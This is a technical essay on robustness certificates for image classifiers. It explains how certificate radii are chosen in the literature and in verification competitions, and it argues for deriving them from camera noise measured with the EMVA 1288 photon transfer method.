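# Deriving perturbation budgets for robustness certificates from measured sensor noise

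## What a robustness certificate proves and what its radius means

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network's output stays the same, or stays within a tolerance, for every input in a stated set around one given input. Researchers call that set the perturbation set. When the set consists of all inputs within a certain distance of the given input, that distance is called the radius and is usually written ε (epsilon).

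Certificates grew out of computer security. In the early 2010s, researchers found that they could change an image classifier's output with alterations too small for a person to notice, and they called the altered images adversarial examples. Defences that withstood known attacks often failed against new ones, so researchers wanted proofs of robustness. Electronic noise, vibration and rain also alter the images from a car's camera, without an attacker. A certificate covers these alterations if they stay inside the perturbation set. Whether they do depends on the size of the set, which researchers usually take from benchmark convention in published work.

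### Local robustness at one image

In road-sign classification, a camera photographs the road, other software cuts out the small rectangle that contains a sign, and a neural network assigns the rectangle to a class such as "speed limit 80" or "turn left". *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) proposes three such networks for verification, all trained on a public collection of German sign photographs in 43 classes. One of the networks takes images of 30 by 30 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so an input x is a list of 2,700 numbers, each between 0 and 255. The network computes 43 scores from x and outputs the class with the highest score.

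A network f is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if the following holds:

for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

Here d is some distance between inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition in this form. It is difficult to prove mainly because it must hold for every input within the radius. If one colour value in the original image is 24 and ε is 10, that value may lie anywhere from 14 to 34, and the other 2,699 values can each vary independently by up to 10 as well. A verification program searches within those limits for a counterexample, an input for which one of the other 42 scores reaches the score of the original class. The certificate holds if the program proves that no counterexample exists.

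Counterexamples occur at small radii. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) shows an 80 km/h sign that a model classifies as 30 km/h after a change within a radius of 3. The model was gradient boosted, not a neural network.

Some driving networks output a number instead of a class, so a certificate for them has to show that the output stays close enough to the original, rather than identical. Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, trained a network to locate the centre of the car's lane in an image and let its output deviate by a tolerance Δ. This tolerance could be based on how much the labels vary. In Cheng's preliminary trials, two attempts to mark the lane centre on the same 1,280-pixel-wide image commonly differed by 10 pixels. The output tolerance can therefore rest on a measurement, but the input radius usually doesn't.

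### L-infinity and L2 distance

The literature mostly uses two distances. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single input value. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs when each value is treated as a coordinate.

If noise changes the three pixels of a grey image from 100, 150 and 200 to 104, 147 and 200, the changes are 4, −3 and 0. The L-infinity distance is 4, and the L2 distance is √(16 + 9 + 0) = 5. If all three pixels had changed by 4, the L-infinity distance would still be 4, but the L2 distance would be √48, or about 6.9. Small changes across many pixels add up in the L2 distance but not in the L-infinity distance, which depends only on the largest change.

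An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Networks commonly receive these values divided by 255, so papers write radii as fractions. An L-infinity radius of 8/255, about 0.031, lets every colour value rise or fall by up to 8 levels. Each of the 2,700 values in the small road-sign image can then take 17 whole-number settings (fewer near 0 or 255), which gives up to about 10^3322 different images, far too many to test one by one.

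Converting between L2 and L-infinity distance depends on the number of values in the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an L2 radius of 1.0 on the 0-to-1 scale permits a change of 255 levels to one pixel, 25 levels to each of 100 pixels, or 8 levels to each of 1,000. If the change is spread evenly over every value, the same radius permits about 4.9 levels per value on the road-sign image, which has 2,700 values, and less than one level per value on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *Position* that, for an input with d values, an L2 certificate of radius r guarantees nothing about L-infinity changes larger than r/√d. Camera noise affects practically every pixel at once, so the evenly spread figure is the relevant one for a camera.

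### Certifiers that bound or search the outputs

Deterministic certifiers work directly on the network's arithmetic. The simplest method calculates an interval of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b + 60, where a and b are colour values, a between 14 and 34 and b between 90 and 110. The smallest result is 2 × 14 − 110 + 60 = −22, and the largest is 2 × 34 − 90 + 60 = 38. The result then commonly goes through the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the neuron passes on a value between 0 and 38. The certifier repeats this for every neuron until it has limits on all 43 scores. If the lower limit for "speed limit 80" is above the upper limit for every other class, the network chooses "speed limit 80" for every input in the set.

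Interval limits are safe but loose. They are computed as if all neurons could reach their extremes together, which they cannot because they share inputs, so the certifier may fail to certify an image on which the network is robust. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, call such methods incomplete. A complete method always settles the question, given enough time. For example, it may split the problem into a case where a neuron outputs zero and a case where it does not, compute tighter limits in each, and keep splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample. Complete verification is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of known methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines a refined form of bounding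 with this kind of splitting.

These tools have had little success with road signs. In the 2023 competition, four of the seven tools returned answers on Postovan and Erașcu's benchmark of 45 problems, with a limit of eight minutes per problem. None of them proved robustness on any problem, and all their correct answers were counterexamples. By 2026, at least half of the competing teams had voted to have the benchmark scored, and it had moved into the competition's regular track.

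Another deterministic method avoids the search by building the network so that its scores can change only at a limited rate. If L is the largest possible change in the scores per unit of change in the input (the Lipschitz constant), the certified L2 radius is the top score's lead over the runner-up, divided by L√2. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.6, the radius is 0.42. Brau and colleagues stress that this takes little computation, since one ordinary run of the network yields the certificate. However, engineers have to design and train the network for this method from the start.

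### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. The method makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common class. This vote is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to the vote and not to the original network. Its L2 radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA)

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, pA is a lower bound on the probability that the original network returns the winning class on a noisy copy, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the radius grows as the vote becomes more lopsided.

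Cohen and colleagues prove the certificate by finding the worst case among all networks that return the winning class with probability pA. For any given shift of the image, the worst case is a network whose decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. A shift of L2 length s lowers that network's probability of returning the winning class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σ), which stays above one half exactly when s is smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). The same shift leaves every other such network with at least this probability.

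In practice nobody can compute the probability exactly, so the method estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on pA, with at most a 0.1% chance of reporting a radius that is too large. Suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "speed limit 80". Then the lower bound is about 0.989, and with σ = 0.25 the radius is about 0.57. If the lower bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023, *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*).

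The engineer chooses σ, and it need not be related to the noise of any sensor. In the example, σ corresponds to about 64 stored levels per colour value, far more noise than one would tolerate from a working camera. The resulting radius, spread evenly over the 2,700 values, is less than 3 levels each. Nandi and colleagues treat σ as something to tune. They certified a network trained with noise of 1.00 using noise of 0.80, and got a larger average radius than with matching values. Raising σ also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images at σ = 0.25 and on 44% at σ = 1.00.

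### Sets that a physical parameter defines

The distance between pixel values poorly describes many things that happen to a camera. If the camera turns by two degrees, the edge of a sign moves across pixels that used to show sky, so some values change by a hundred levels or more although the picture looks almost the same. Cullen and colleagues note that perturbation sets based on these distances are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

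The alternative is to define the set by the physical quantity that varies, for example as all images that result when the camera turns by between −2 and +2 degrees, or when the light brightens by up to a stated amount. The limits on that quantity, called the parameter range, replace the radius ε. A set defined this way can be far smaller than a distance-based set that contains it. If brightening adds the same number of levels, up to 30, to every value, the resulting images lie on a single line. An L-infinity set needs a radius of 30 to include that line, so it also includes every pattern of independent changes of up to 30 levels, most of which no change in the light could produce.

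*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which a generator network draws a camera image of a vehicle at a given distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The perturbation set consists of a small range of distances and of four numbers that vary the surroundings, so it has five dimensions instead of thousands. A certificate over that set holds for the images the generator draws from it, but does not show how well those images match a real camera's.

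A network's robustness to one kind of perturbation set is a poor guide to its robustness to another. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested two road-sign classifiers, without certifying them, against many kinds of change. Both scored at least 93.9% for robustness to Gaussian noise, rotation and uniform changes of brightness. For L-infinity changes, one scored about 50% and the other, which was more accurate on unaltered images, scored almost zero. The strengths of the changes are not on a common scale, so the scores do not show which kind of change is most dangerous. Part of the gap probably reflects the difference between random noise and a change chosen to do the most damage. A certificate always concerns the worst change in the set, so it gives a stronger guarantee than random noise requires, and a failure to certify does not show that ordinary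 noise would cause an error.

### What a valid certificate leaves open

A certificate proves that the output is stable, but a stable output can be wrong. If the network assigns an 80 km/h sign to the 30 km/h class, a certificate at that image guarantees the 30 km/h class throughout the neighbourhood. Cullen and colleagues describe an extreme case, a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which can be certified everywhere but is useless. When researchers evaluate a network on test images, they therefore count only the images that are both correctly classified and certified. This check requires labels, which images captured on the road don't have.

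A certificate also covers only a small region around one image, as Grese and Pasareanu point out in *Verification of the learned model*. The road-sign benchmark checks just three images per network. Designers would ideally have guarantees for every relevant input, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes, but most verifiers analyse the neighbourhoods one at a time. Smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks ease the problem because they can compute a new radius for each camera image. Smoothing is slow, however, and took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet image on 2019 hardware.

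A proof may also not hold exactly for the running software, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while a computer in a car rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues had to tighten the competition's rules for this reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both answers counting as correct. Since 2026, the altered input has to respect the limits exactly, though borderline cases can still differ between implementations.

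### The certificate inside a safety argument

A developer who wants to put the road-sign classifier in a vehicle needs a safety argument, which is a structured case that the system is acceptably safe. It consists of claims, evidence for them, and assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims. For example, the developer might claim that camera noise does not change the class the classifier assigns to a speed-limit sign. The evidence would be certificates of radius ε for many correctly classified images of such signs, and the connecting assumption would be that the camera's noise moves an image by no more than ε.

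No certifier can check that assumption, and such an argument may lack other steps too. A certifier either takes ε as an input or computes the largest ε that the network can withstand, and both values describe only the network. How far noise moves an image depends on the sensor, its temperature and exposure, and the processing between the sensor and the network. A developer who sets ε = 8/255 is asserting that noise never shifts any colour value by more than eight levels, and someone has to check this by measuring the noise from the camera on the car.

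## How published work chooses the radius

Most papers on robustness take their radii from earlier papers on attacks and defences. Much of that work used two sets of small images, MNIST (grey images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes). Common L-infinity radii are 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, papers on randomized smoothing usually report L2 radii from 0.5 upward.

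### Where the common values come from

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early argument about the size of ε that took the sensor into account. It argued that an 8-bit image cannot record differences smaller than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to changes that the sensor or the storage format would discard. In the paper's main example, a network changes its answer after a change of 0.007 per value, the smallest step of an 8-bit image on that network's input scale.

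This argument concerns the precision of stored numbers, not noise. If noise shifts a pixel by five levels, an 8-bit image records the shift accurately. The argument supports a radius of about one level but does not justify 8/255.

For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used a radius of 0.25 for a different reason. Nearly every pixel in these images represents either ink or no ink, so they argued that a classifier should handle changes within a range 0.5 wide, and people can still read the altered digits. For CIFAR-10, they used 0.1 on rescaled pixel values and gave no reason.

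In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for photographs. They studied adversarial training, which means training a network on images that an attack has altered to cause errors. They wanted the perturbation set to capture which images look alike to people, but their main text does not explain how they got from that aim to either number, and they left better notions of similarity to future research. The MNIST radius is about 76 levels out of 255, almost ten times the radius for photographs.

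Later experiments suggest that 0.3 is close to the largest radius this kind of training can achieve on MNIST. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes training at radii from 0.1 to 1.0, which failed above 0.3, where the changes are plainly visible. Above 0.5 no classifier can succeed, because an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that rounding every pixel to black or white first makes an ordinary network about as robust as Mądry and colleagues'. The large radius is feasible because the digits are almost purely black and white. Rounding road photographs this way would destroy much of the information in them.

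The smaller radii are much easier to certify, which probably helps explain their popularity. Ladner and colleagues give figures for one network design trained at two radii on CIFAR-10. The network trained at 2/255 classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and a verifier certified 66.0% of all images as both correct and robust. At 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

The L2 radii for ImageNet depend heavily on the method's settings. With the sampling that Cohen and colleagues used for randomized smoothing, the lower bound on pA cannot exceed about 0.99993, even if all the noisy copies receive the same class. The largest possible radius is therefore about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 3.8 for σ = 1.00. These limits do not depend on the cameras that took the photographs.

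### What the verification competition specifies

In the verification competition VNN-COMP, benchmark proposers also choose the perturbation sets, and the competition reports reproduce their descriptions. None of the image benchmarks described in the 2025 and 2026 reports takes the size of its perturbation set from a sensor. The table lists several of these benchmarks from the 2026 edition.

| Benchmark | Perturbation set | Reason given for its size |
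|---|---|---|
| Road signs | L-infinity radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 levels | None |
| Vision transformers (a type of network) on CIFAR-10 | L-infinity radius of 1/255 | None |
| Certified training on CIFAR-10 | L-infinity radii of 2/255 and 8/255 | Matches the radius used in training |
| Certified training on TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) | L-infinity radius of 1/255 | Matches the radius used in training |
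| VGGNet16 on ImageNet | Changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them | None |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | Camera movements such as 0.00001 m or 0.00025 degrees | None |

Postovan and Erașcu, who proposed the road-sign benchmark, mention that shade, faded colours, and changes of perspective and lighting make signs hard to recognise, but they do not connect the radii to any of these. A graded series of radii helps to show where a network or a verifier starts to fail, but not whether a radius of 3 or 15 is right for a particular camera. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same five values.

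Several proposers selected their problems by difficulty. For the vision transformers, they removed images on which an attack succeeded and images that a simple verifier could already certify. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a benchmark called OVAL21, in which the radius itself depends on difficulty. Its proposers ran two searches for each image, one of which looked for the largest radius at which a popular attack still failed. They then set

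ε = ⅓ · ε_lb + ⅔ · ε_ub

where ε_lb is the smaller and ε_ub the larger of the two results. If the searches returned 2/255 and 5/255, the radius would be 4/255. Problems from OVAL21 were still in use in 2026, as raw material for a benchmark that makes old problems harder.

This is a sensible way to compare verifiers, since problems that all of them or none of them can solve do not help tell them apart. But the resulting radius depends on the network, the image and the attack, so a better attack would change it even if the camera stayed the same.

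A perturbation set expressed in physical units can also be unrealistic. The MetaRoom benchmark covers real camera movements, but a rotation of 0.00025 degrees shifts the line of sight by only about 0.04 mm at 10 m. Another benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, uses readings from sensors that monitor aircraft components. It changes between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40%, but its description does not relate these percentages to the accuracy of the sensors.

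The benchmark that comes closest to basing its perturbation budget on measurements uses text. It generates variants of a sentence that preserve its meaning, converts each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and takes the smallest box that contains them all. One could do the same with a camera by photographing an unchanged scene many times and recording the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The next photograph could still fall outside the box, so one would also have to estimate how often that happens.

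### Substitutes for a measurement

The usual justification for a small radius is that people cannot see the change. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the original motivation for perturbation sets based on distances such as L2 and L-infinity. But invisibility is hard to define, so *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses the L-infinity distance as the most popular substitute for a definition, while conceding that such distances measure visual similarity poorly.

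Even a perfect measure of visibility would not give a radius for sensor noise. An attacker may have a reason to keep a change invisible, but the size of sensor noise doesn't depend on what people can see. The grain in a photograph taken at night is often easy to see, and the network in the car still has to classify the sign. In bright light the noise may be far below what people can notice, and a radius set by visibility would then be needlessly large.

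The distance between classes gives an upper limit on the radius. Suppose the two most similar training images from different classes are 40 levels apart in L-infinity distance. A classifier that assigns every input to the class of the nearest training image is then robust around each training image at any radius below 20. At larger radii the sets around the two images can overlap, and no classifier can be both correct and robust at both. Mangal and colleagues build on 2020 work of this kind by Yang and colleagues, and argue that accuracy and robustness need not conflict if the classes are far enough apart. A radius below the limit is therefore achievable in principle. But the distance between an 80 sign and a 30 sign is unrelated to the camera's noise, so the limit cannot show that a radius is large enough to cover that noise.

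Hu and colleagues proposed in 2022 to set the radius by human performance on degraded images. Images are degraded step by step until people's answers start to get worse, and the network must stay reliable up to that point. This criterion depends on whether people can still do the task rather than whether they can see the change, since a driver can often read a sign through visible noise or blur. It also works for physical quantities such as brightness.

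However, a range based on what people can read sets a standard for how well a network should perform and does not predict the conditions the network will meet. If people can read signs through three times the noise that the camera ever produces, the range is larger than the noise requires. The range is too small if the camera produces more noise at night than people can read through, because the network will then receive images outside it. A developer could exclude such conditions from the operational design domain (the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to operate), but would need to measure the noise to know which conditions to exclude.

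### Reporting the largest radius a network withstands

Some researchers compute the critical epsilon of each image, the largest radius at which the network is still robust there, instead of fixing a radius in advance. Brau and colleagues note that a complete verifier can find this value by repeatedly halving the search interval. If the value lies between 0 and 16 levels, the first run tests 8, the second tests 4 or 12 depending on the result, and six runs narrow the interval to a quarter of a level. Each run can be slow, so researchers often settle for a lower bound.

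In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues object that the usual measure, the share of test images on which a network is robust at a fixed ε, depends strongly on ε, and that choosing ε well takes an expert. They start from the distribution of critical epsilons (the largest radius at which the network is robust on each image) over many correctly classified images. The user states what share of images may fail, for example 5%, and the robustness margin is the largest radius at which the network is robust on the remaining 95%. In their hypothetical illustration, the margin is 0.44, while the network is robust on only 8% of the images at a radius of 2.

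In the reported experiments, about 100 images were enough for the method to identify the more robust of two networks, assuming that the critical epsilons roughly follow a log-normal distribution. Without that assumption, it needed at least 200.

Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that practitioners find it easier to choose an acceptable failure rate than a radius. This is convincing for comparing two networks, but in a safety argument the margin still has to be compared with the sensor's noise. A margin of 0.44 would be ample for a camera whose noise stays below 0.2, but too small for one whose noise reaches 2.

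Critical epsilons become more useful once someone has measured the noise. If the perturbation budget (the radius needed to cover the expected noise) were 2, the illustration would show, without another run of the verifier, that 92% of the images have critical epsilons below the budget. Comparing each image's critical epsilon with the noise expected in that scene would be better still. A single margin for the whole collection would hide the fact that the 5% of images that may fail could all be night scenes, which are also likely to be among the noisiest.

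### The dispute over distance-based sets

Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that distance-based sets match few real threats. As Mangal and colleagues summarise the objection, the sets make the modelled attacker too weak, because real attackers do not have to keep their changes small. The sets also make the attacker too strong, because they let the attacker adjust every input value at will, which requires complete control over what the network receives.

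Both points carry over to sensors, but their consequences differ. A set that is too weak omits disturbances that occur in practice. One dead pixel can change a value by 200 levels, which puts the image outside an L-infinity set of radius 8, even if the network's output is still correct. A certificate for that radius does not apply to this image, so an argument that relies on the certificate is incomplete.

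A set that is too strong contains changes that noise will practically never produce. Goodfellow and colleagues' analysis of a single linear neuron shows how large the difference can be. If the neuron has n inputs whose weights have an average size of m, an attacker who changes every input by ε in the most harmful direction shifts the result by

ε · m · n

Random changes partly cancel out. If each input moves up or down by ε at random and all the weights have the same size m, the shift averages zero, with a standard deviation of ε · m · √n. For the road-sign image with 2,700 values, the worst case is therefore about 52 times the typical random shift. Random noise would need an amplitude of about 52 levels to have the same typical effect as a chosen change of one level.

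Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on MNIST also show a large difference between random and chosen changes. They trained one network on images with random changes of up to a fixed size and another on images altered by an attack of the same size. The first network misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked images, depending on the type of noise, and the second misclassified 17.9%. Training on random noise therefore gave little protection against chosen changes.

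*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that the harmful inputs near an image can occupy an exponentially small share of the space around it, in which case random noise would almost never hit them. Brau and colleagues likewise write that harmful changes to an input rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

A certificate for too large a set is still valid, but it requires the network to withstand patterns that the sensor will hardly ever produce. Training for that can reduce the network's accuracy on ordinary images, as the drop from 83.5% to 57.2% on CIFAR-10 suggests. A developer may also reject a network that would have handled real noise well.

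Mangal and colleagues defend distance-based robustness, though they acknowledge that its practical impact remains unclear. They argue mainly that it is a minimal requirement for using a model safely where security matters. This is plausible when there is an attacker, since a network that fails after an invisible change is easy to exploit.

The argument is weaker for sensor noise. A network that fails the requirement may still be fit for its camera, and passing shows that a network is fit only if the radius is at least as large as the noise. The requirement is some indication of a network's general quality, but it does not determine which radius to use.

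They also argue that distance-based robustness is the foundation for other kinds. The competition supports this for the tools. MetaRoom computes the images that a small camera movement produces, records the lowest and highest value of each pixel, and gives verifiers the resulting box. Verifiers built for L-infinity sets can handle such a box without modification. The results carry over less easily, as Berghoff and colleagues' tests of road-sign classifiers showed.

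A third argument is that researchers have to use a simple distance because nobody can formally define which images mean the same to a person. This is a good reason to use a stand-in when the aim is to match human judgement. Sensor noise avoids this difficulty because an engineer can measure it by pointing a camera at an unchanging scene, taking a thousand pictures and calculating how much each pixel varies.

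## Measuring camera noise and following it to the network's input

Repeated pictures of one scene show a pixel's noise only at the brightness it had in that scene. A car's camera must work in light ranging from an unlit road to direct sun, so an engineer also needs a rule that predicts noise from brightness. EMVA 1288, a measurement standard from the European Machine Vision Association, provides one for industrial cameras. EMVA (2021) split Release 4.0 of the standard into two documents. Release 4.0 Linear is for cameras that output unprocessed values proportional to the light, and Release 4.0 General is for cameras that don't.

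### From photons to a digital value

During an exposure, an average of μp photons hit a pixel. A fraction η of them (the quantum efficiency) each release one electron, which gives μe = η · μp electrons. The pixel also holds μd electrons that are there without any light. The camera's electronics turn the total charge into a voltage, amplify it and convert it to a whole number. The linear model sums up these steps in a single factor, the system gain K, which is the number of digital steps per electron. The mean digital value is then

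μy = K · (μe + μd) = μy.dark + K · μe

where μy.dark is the mean value in complete darkness.

Photons arrive at random, so the number of electrons a pixel collects follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A pixel that collects 400 electrons on average therefore varies with a standard deviation of 20. This variation is called shot noise, and every camera has it. The readout circuits add dark noise whether or not there is light, with a variance of σd², where σd is in electrons. Rounding to a whole number adds an error spread evenly over one digital step, with a variance of 1/12 in squared steps.

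The variances of independent errors add up. Multiplying a quantity by K multiplies its variance by K², so the total variance of the digital value is

σy² = K² · (σd² + μe) + 1/12

Nobody can count the electrons directly, but the equation for the mean gives μe = (μy − μy.dark) / K. Substituting this yields

σy² = K² · σd² + 1/12 + K · (μy − μy.dark)

Temporal noise is the random variation between repeated measurements of an unchanged scene. Its variance increases linearly with the signal above the dark value, with slope K. The variance at zero signal gives the dark noise.

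### Pairs of images at many exposures

EMVA needs only two images at each exposure level, because the linear model assumes that all pixels have the same noise. A million pixels can then stand in for a million repetitions. The engineer normally removes the lens, lights the sensor evenly, takes two images y₀ and y₁, and subtracts one from the other. Anything that stays fixed cancels out. Both images contribute noise to the difference, so its variance is twice the temporal variance:

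σy² = ½ · mean of (y₀ − y₁)² − ½ · (μ₀ − μ₁)²

The last term corrects for a small change in overall brightness between the two images. For a sensor with a million pixels, the statistical uncertainty of the result is about 0.14%.

The engineer repeats this at 50 or more exposures between darkness and saturation, and fits a line to the points below 70% of saturation. This procedure is called the photon transfer method. Suppose the variance is 321.5 at 800 steps above the dark value and 641.5 at 1,600 steps. The slope, which equals K, is 320/800 = 0.4 steps per electron. If a pair of dark images gives a variance of 1.52, subtracting 1/12 leaves 1.44, and dividing by K² = 0.16 gives 9, so the dark noise is √9 = 3 electrons.

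These steps can be done without knowing how strong the light was. EMVA requires a calibrated photodiode, but K and the dark noise can be calculated from the digital values alone, and they are enough to predict the noise at any signal level. An engineer who only wants a perturbation budget therefore doesn't need the quantum efficiency.

The camera's settings matter more. EMVA prescribes the lowest practicable gain for the standard measurement and separate measurements for every other setting. A car's camera raises its gain at night, so a data sheet for the lowest gain does not describe its night images. The standard also lets the publisher report typical values, values from one unit or guaranteed limits, as long as the data sheet states which. Anyone writing a safety argument should check this before quoting a number.

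The procedure can be done outside a sensor manufacturer's laboratory. Borek (2023), in *Implementation of EMVA 1288 Standard Release 4.0 for Characterization of Image Sensors*, applied both the linear and the non-linear model to a commercial single-lens reflex camera, though imperfect test conditions caused complications.

### An example sensor

A hypothetical sensor has the values just calculated and reaches full scale at 10,000 electrons. Its noise in electrons is √(9 + μe), ignoring the small rounding error. Multiplying by 255/10,000 converts the noise to the 8-bit scale that papers use for certificate radii.

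| Signal (electrons) | Noise (electrons) | Noise on a linear scale | Noise after a tone curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.4 | 0.14/255 | 1.9/255 |
| 2,000 | 44.8 | 1.1/255 | 1.25/255 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.6/255 | 1.2/255 |

On the linear scale, the noise in a white area is almost 19 times the noise in a nearly black one. The white area still looks cleaner because its signal is 100 times its noise, compared with 3.7 times in the dark area. If the same radius applies to every pixel, one that suits the white areas is far too large for the dark ones.

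Networks usually receive values that have passed through a tone curve, which brightens the darker parts of the picture. A common curve raises the signal x, as a fraction of full scale, to the power 1/2.2. It multiplies a small change in x by its slope at that point:

slope = (1/2.2) · x^(1/2.2 − 1)

EMVA's Release 4.0 General uses the same rule to relate noise at a camera's input to noise at its output. At 20 electrons, x is 0.002 and the slope is 13.5, so noise of 0.14/255 becomes 1.9/255. The slope falls to about 1.1 at 2,000 electrons and 0.45 at full scale.

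After the tone curve, the darkest area is the noisiest, and the other two are nearly equal. Shot noise grows with the square root of the signal, while the curve's slope falls slightly faster than the square root rises, so the two almost cancel. Dark noise doesn't depend on the signal, and the steep part of the curve amplifies it. A single radius therefore fits better after the tone curve than before it, except near black, where the slope keeps rising as the signal falls.

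The table lists standard deviations. A pixel deviates by more than one standard deviation in roughly one image out of three, so a certified radius has to be larger than the listed value.

### What the temporal variance omits

Subtracting two images also removes errors that can matter to a network. Pixels differ slightly in their dark value (dark signal nonuniformity) and in their sensitivity to light (photo response nonuniformity). These errors are the same in every photograph from the same camera, so taking a thousand photographs would not reveal them either.

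Whether fixed-pattern noise belongs in the perturbation budget depends on the image at the centre of the certificate. If that image came from the camera installed in the car, it already contains the fixed pattern, and only temporal noise can change it. If it came from a different camera, the difference between the two cameras' patterns is a further disturbance, and its size varies from camera to camera.

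EMVA extracts the fixed pattern from the same pair of images. The engineer multiplies the images pixel by pixel instead of subtracting them, takes the mean of the result and subtracts the product of the two image means. Temporal noise is independent in the two images, so it averages out and leaves the variance of the fixed pattern. The standard then splits this variance into contributions from rows, columns and single pixels. The split is useful because a faint stripe across the whole image may affect a network differently from scattered variation with the same overall variance.

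EMVA sets no threshold for defective pixels because applications differ in what they tolerate. It asks for histograms of how far each pixel deviates from the mean, on a logarithmic scale that makes a single outlier visible among millions of normal pixels. Engineers can use these histograms to count the pixels that would exceed a proposed radius even without temporal noise.

Heat increases the temporal noise. Thermal energy releases electrons in the sensor at a rate called the dark current. Their number also follows a Poisson distribution, so the variance of the dark noise rises by one for each thermal electron collected during the exposure. Suppose the example sensor's dark current is 20 electrons per second at 25 °C and doubles with every 8 degrees. At 65 °C it is 640 electrons per second, or 9.6 electrons in a 15-millisecond exposure. The dark noise rises from about 3 electrons to √(9 +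 9.6) = 4.3. At a signal of 20 electrons, the noise after the tone curve rises from 1.9/255 to 2.1/255.

That is a small increase, but it would be larger with a longer exposure or a leakier sensor. EMVA dropped the doubling formula in Release 4.0 because many modern sensors no longer follow it, and now asks only for the measured data. The standard also makes measurements at several temperatures optional. An automotive developer should treat these measurements as necessary, because a camera behind a windscreen in summer gets much hotter than a laboratory.

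### Why the linear model stops at raw data

Release 4.0 Linear assumes that each pixel's noise is independent of every other pixel's. Colour reconstruction, denoising and edge sharpening all break this assumption, and EMVA rules out the linear version for cameras that apply them.

A colour sensor has a mosaic of filters, so each pixel records only one colour. A simple reconstruction method fills in a missing green value with the average of the four nearest green ones. If each of those has independent noise σ, the average has noise σ/2, and its correlation with each of the four is 0.5. Sharpening increases the noise. For example, a filter that doubles a pixel's value and subtracts the mean of four neighbours raises the noise to √(4 + ¼) · σ, about 2.06σ.

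Processing of this kind also makes the photon transfer method give wrong results. If a camera averages pairs of pixels before output, the variance halves at every brightness. The plot is still a straight line, but its slope is K/2, so the engineer would conclude that the sensor collects twice as many electrons as it does. A straight line therefore doesn't prove that the data are raw. Checking for correlation between neighbouring pixels in the difference image can help detect such processing.

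In cars, this processing starts on the sensor chip. *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, describes chips that correct defective pixels, adjust tones and apply simple denoising before they send out data. A separate processor then reconstructs the colours, reduces the number of bits per value and may correct tones, denoise further, resize the image and compress it. Many of these steps are specific to the manufacturer, so a developer who buys the camera may be unable to calculate how they change the noise and then has to measure the effect.

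### Measuring or certifying beyond the raw data

Release 4.0 General treats the camera as a black box. The engineer takes essentially the same images as for the linear version and records the mean and variance of the output at each exposure, without dividing the variance into sources. The noise may be correlated between pixels but must be independent from one image to the next, which excludes denoising that blends successive frames.

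The result is a curve of noise against brightness for one configuration of the camera. It comes with no K or noise model, so it cannot be extended to a gain or temperature that nobody measured. The test images are also uniform, and many denoisers smooth flat areas more than edges, so the noise around the digits on a speed-limit sign may be larger than the curve shows.

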